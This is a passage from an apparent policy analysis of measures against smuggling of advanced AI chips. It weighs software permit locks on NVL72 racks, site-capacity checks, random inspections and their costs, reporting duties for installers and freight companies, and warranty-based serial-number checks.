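A single flaw in a software lock could free every chip of the same model, while somebody who defeats the lock on one machine tool may still have to work on the next. A fault in the permit system could also stop honest customers' data centres. The United States would gain the power to switch off computers in allied countries, which their governments may not accept. Owners of existing chips could refuse the update, so the lock would mostly affect hardware that Nvidia has yet to sell.

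A more limited lock could require a permit only for the software that configures the links in an NVL72. Without a permit, a diverted rack would work only as 18 separate four-GPU computers. If the permit system failed, an honest owner could still use the GPUs this way.

### Checks on sites and the people who handle hardware

Size helps when officials or sellers check whether a site could run what the buyer has ordered, as it could have helped in the Keelung case. A seller could ask for proof of power, cooling and floor space before delivery. It could also confirm the power supply with the electricity company instead of relying on the buyer's documents, which may include false leases like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

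Sending an engineer to check the site adds little to the cost of a large order. At the late 2025 American price of $500,000 per server, the Keelung order would have cost $65 million, and a $10,000 visit would have added less than 0.02%. The engineer should not report to the people who want the sale. Nvidia is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the board as well as to Huang, but that helps only if the site inspectors report to this officer rather than to the regional sales office.

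A capacity check works especially well for racks, because few buildings can power and cool one. It works badly for small orders, since many offices could power one eight-GPU server. It also doesn't stop a buyer with a suitable data centre from moving the equipment out later.

Repeat inspections address that problem if the owner can't predict them. The Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits, but Rehman objects that it doesn't require them to be random, so an owner could prepare for each visit. Suppose inspectors visit a site on random dates, four times a year on average, and a smuggler needs a week to remove the equipment. The chance of a visit during that week is only about 7%, so inspectors would seldom catch the equipment leaving. They would, however, find the empty racks about three months later on average. Company-1 bought an average of about $100 million of servers a month over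 two years, so finding out after three months could have prevented most of its purchases.

The inspections would require many more staff. Visiting 500 sites four times a year would take 2,000 visits, more than the total number of end-use checks the bureau reported for all controlled goods in fiscal 2023. At $10,000 each, the visits would cost $20 million a year, about the price of 40 B300 servers in the United States. Trained inspectors and host governments' consent may be harder to obtain than the money. Signals from the chips could reduce the number of visits by showing which sites have stopped transmitting.

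Governments could also require installers, freight companies and repairers to report suspicious work, as banks already report suspicious payments. For racks, installers are the most promising of the three because they see the site, the power supply and the serial numbers. Freight companies see less, so requiring them to report would help only if the shipping papers described the goods well enough for a carrier to recognise a problem.

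The repairers in Shenzhen are beyond the reach of American law and have no reason to report their own customers. But when manufacturers receive requests for warranty service, parts or firmware, they could use the serial numbers to check where each machine is declared to be. The records for this already exist, since a warranty database helped to identify the rack in Shanghai. The check would miss buyers who never contact the manufacturer, but those buyers would have to do without its parts and support.
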